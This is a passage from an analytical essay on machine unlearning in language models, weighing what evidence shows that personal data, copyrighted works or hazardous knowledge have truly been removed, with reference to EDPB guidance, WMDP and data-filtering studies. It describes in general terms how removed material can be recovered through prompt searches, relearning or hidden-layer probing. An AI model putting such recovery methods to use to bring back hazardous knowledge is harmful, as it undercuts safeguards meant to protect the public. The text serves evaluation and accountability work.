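- The EDPB's list of possible tests includes membership inference, so a model might fail by revealing that someone's record was in the training data, even if it reveals none of the contents.

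The EDPB accepts that a public model may need more testing than one only employees can use. It also warns authorities that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. If the developer's documents don't show that its measures worked, an authority may find that the developer has failed to meet its duty of accountability. A developer who relies on unlearning should therefore keep the failed searches and the controls as well as the final scores.

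In its December 2024 opinion, the EDPB told authorities to use the most recent European guidance. It was then planning new guidelines on anonymisation, so a developer should check for newer guidance before relying on these details.

### Copyright

A publisher who objects to a model reciting a novel needs evidence about whether the model can still produce long passages, including in response to unusual prompts. Schwarzschild and colleagues' search for short prompts provides this better than trivia questions do. The publisher may accept a model that can still summarize the plot.

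Al Mahmud and colleagues say that preventing verbatim reproduction is enough. That seems too narrow, because copyright can also cover close paraphrases and adaptations. What is enough also depends on the legal complaint. If a court treats a memorized passage in the weights as a copy, passing an output test won't settle the case. If the complaint is that the developer used the work without permission, even perfect unlearning doesn't change what happened during training.

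Houghton (2026) reports in *Can AI Unlearn Music?* that AI firms say they can remove music from their models after training, and questions whether they can. Such a claim means little unless the firm says whether the model can no longer reproduce a recording, can no longer imitate it closely, or no longer benefits from it in any way. The last would require the model to be equivalent to one that never trained on the recording.

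### Hazardous knowledge

Hazardous knowledge is removed to prevent harm, so the threshold depends on what a capable user could achieve with the model. One recovered hazardous fact may matter very little, whereas one recovered home address is a complete failure for the person who lives there. An average score is therefore more useful for hazardous knowledge than for personal data, though a few hazardous facts may matter much more than the rest. Xu and colleagues point out that WMDP measures answers to questions, not harmful action.

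The evidence needed to support a claim, like the choice of search, depends on what access users have. A claim about published weights needs relearning tests, while a claim about a chatbot needs a search against the complete product with its filters on.

OpenAI relied on filtering instead of unlearning for at least one open-weight model. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it removed harmful material, especially on biosecurity, from the model's pretraining data. This account of how OpenAI prepared the data does not by itself show what the model can't do.

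A model may still be dangerous even if it is equivalent to one that never saw the material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering as a safeguard for published models, found that filtered models can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a related problem in models trained on DNA and protein sequences. Developers had filtered dangerous pathogens out of the data, but researchers found that harmful knowledge may remain in the hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it. The models may have inferred it from related organisms. If so, a developer could truthfully claim that a model never saw the pathogens even though it could still be dangerous.

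### Does one leak mean that the data were not deleted?

On a strict view, a model has not forgotten a fact if any prompt, however hard to find, can make it output that fact. If the model could have learned the fact only from the forget set, the fact is still in the weights. Making data hard to retrieve does not satisfy a request to delete it. Retrieval may also get easier, since a researcher may publish a better search method after people have downloaded the weights, when nobody can recall them.

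On the practical view, an absolute standard is hard to meet and hard to use. Apart from retraining and a few designs that prepare for deletion in advance, no method has a good claim to meet it. It also puts a model that leaks on the first question in the same category as one that leaks after a million attempts by an expert, though the first is far more likely to harm someone. The GDPR takes the practical approach in its test of reasonably likely means, and Al Mahmud and colleagues appeal to the same law when they argue for partial but guaranteed forgetting.

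Much of the disagreement comes from using "deleted" for both a fact about the weights and a judgement about risk. A genuine leak shows that the information is still in the weights, but the chance of anyone obtaining it may still be insignificant unless the leak was easy to produce. Judging the risk seems the right way to decide whether a developer may release a model, provided that someone repeats the assessment as attacks improve. But a developer who has shown only that the risk is low should say that recovery is difficult, and by which methods, and should not tell people that their data have been deleted.
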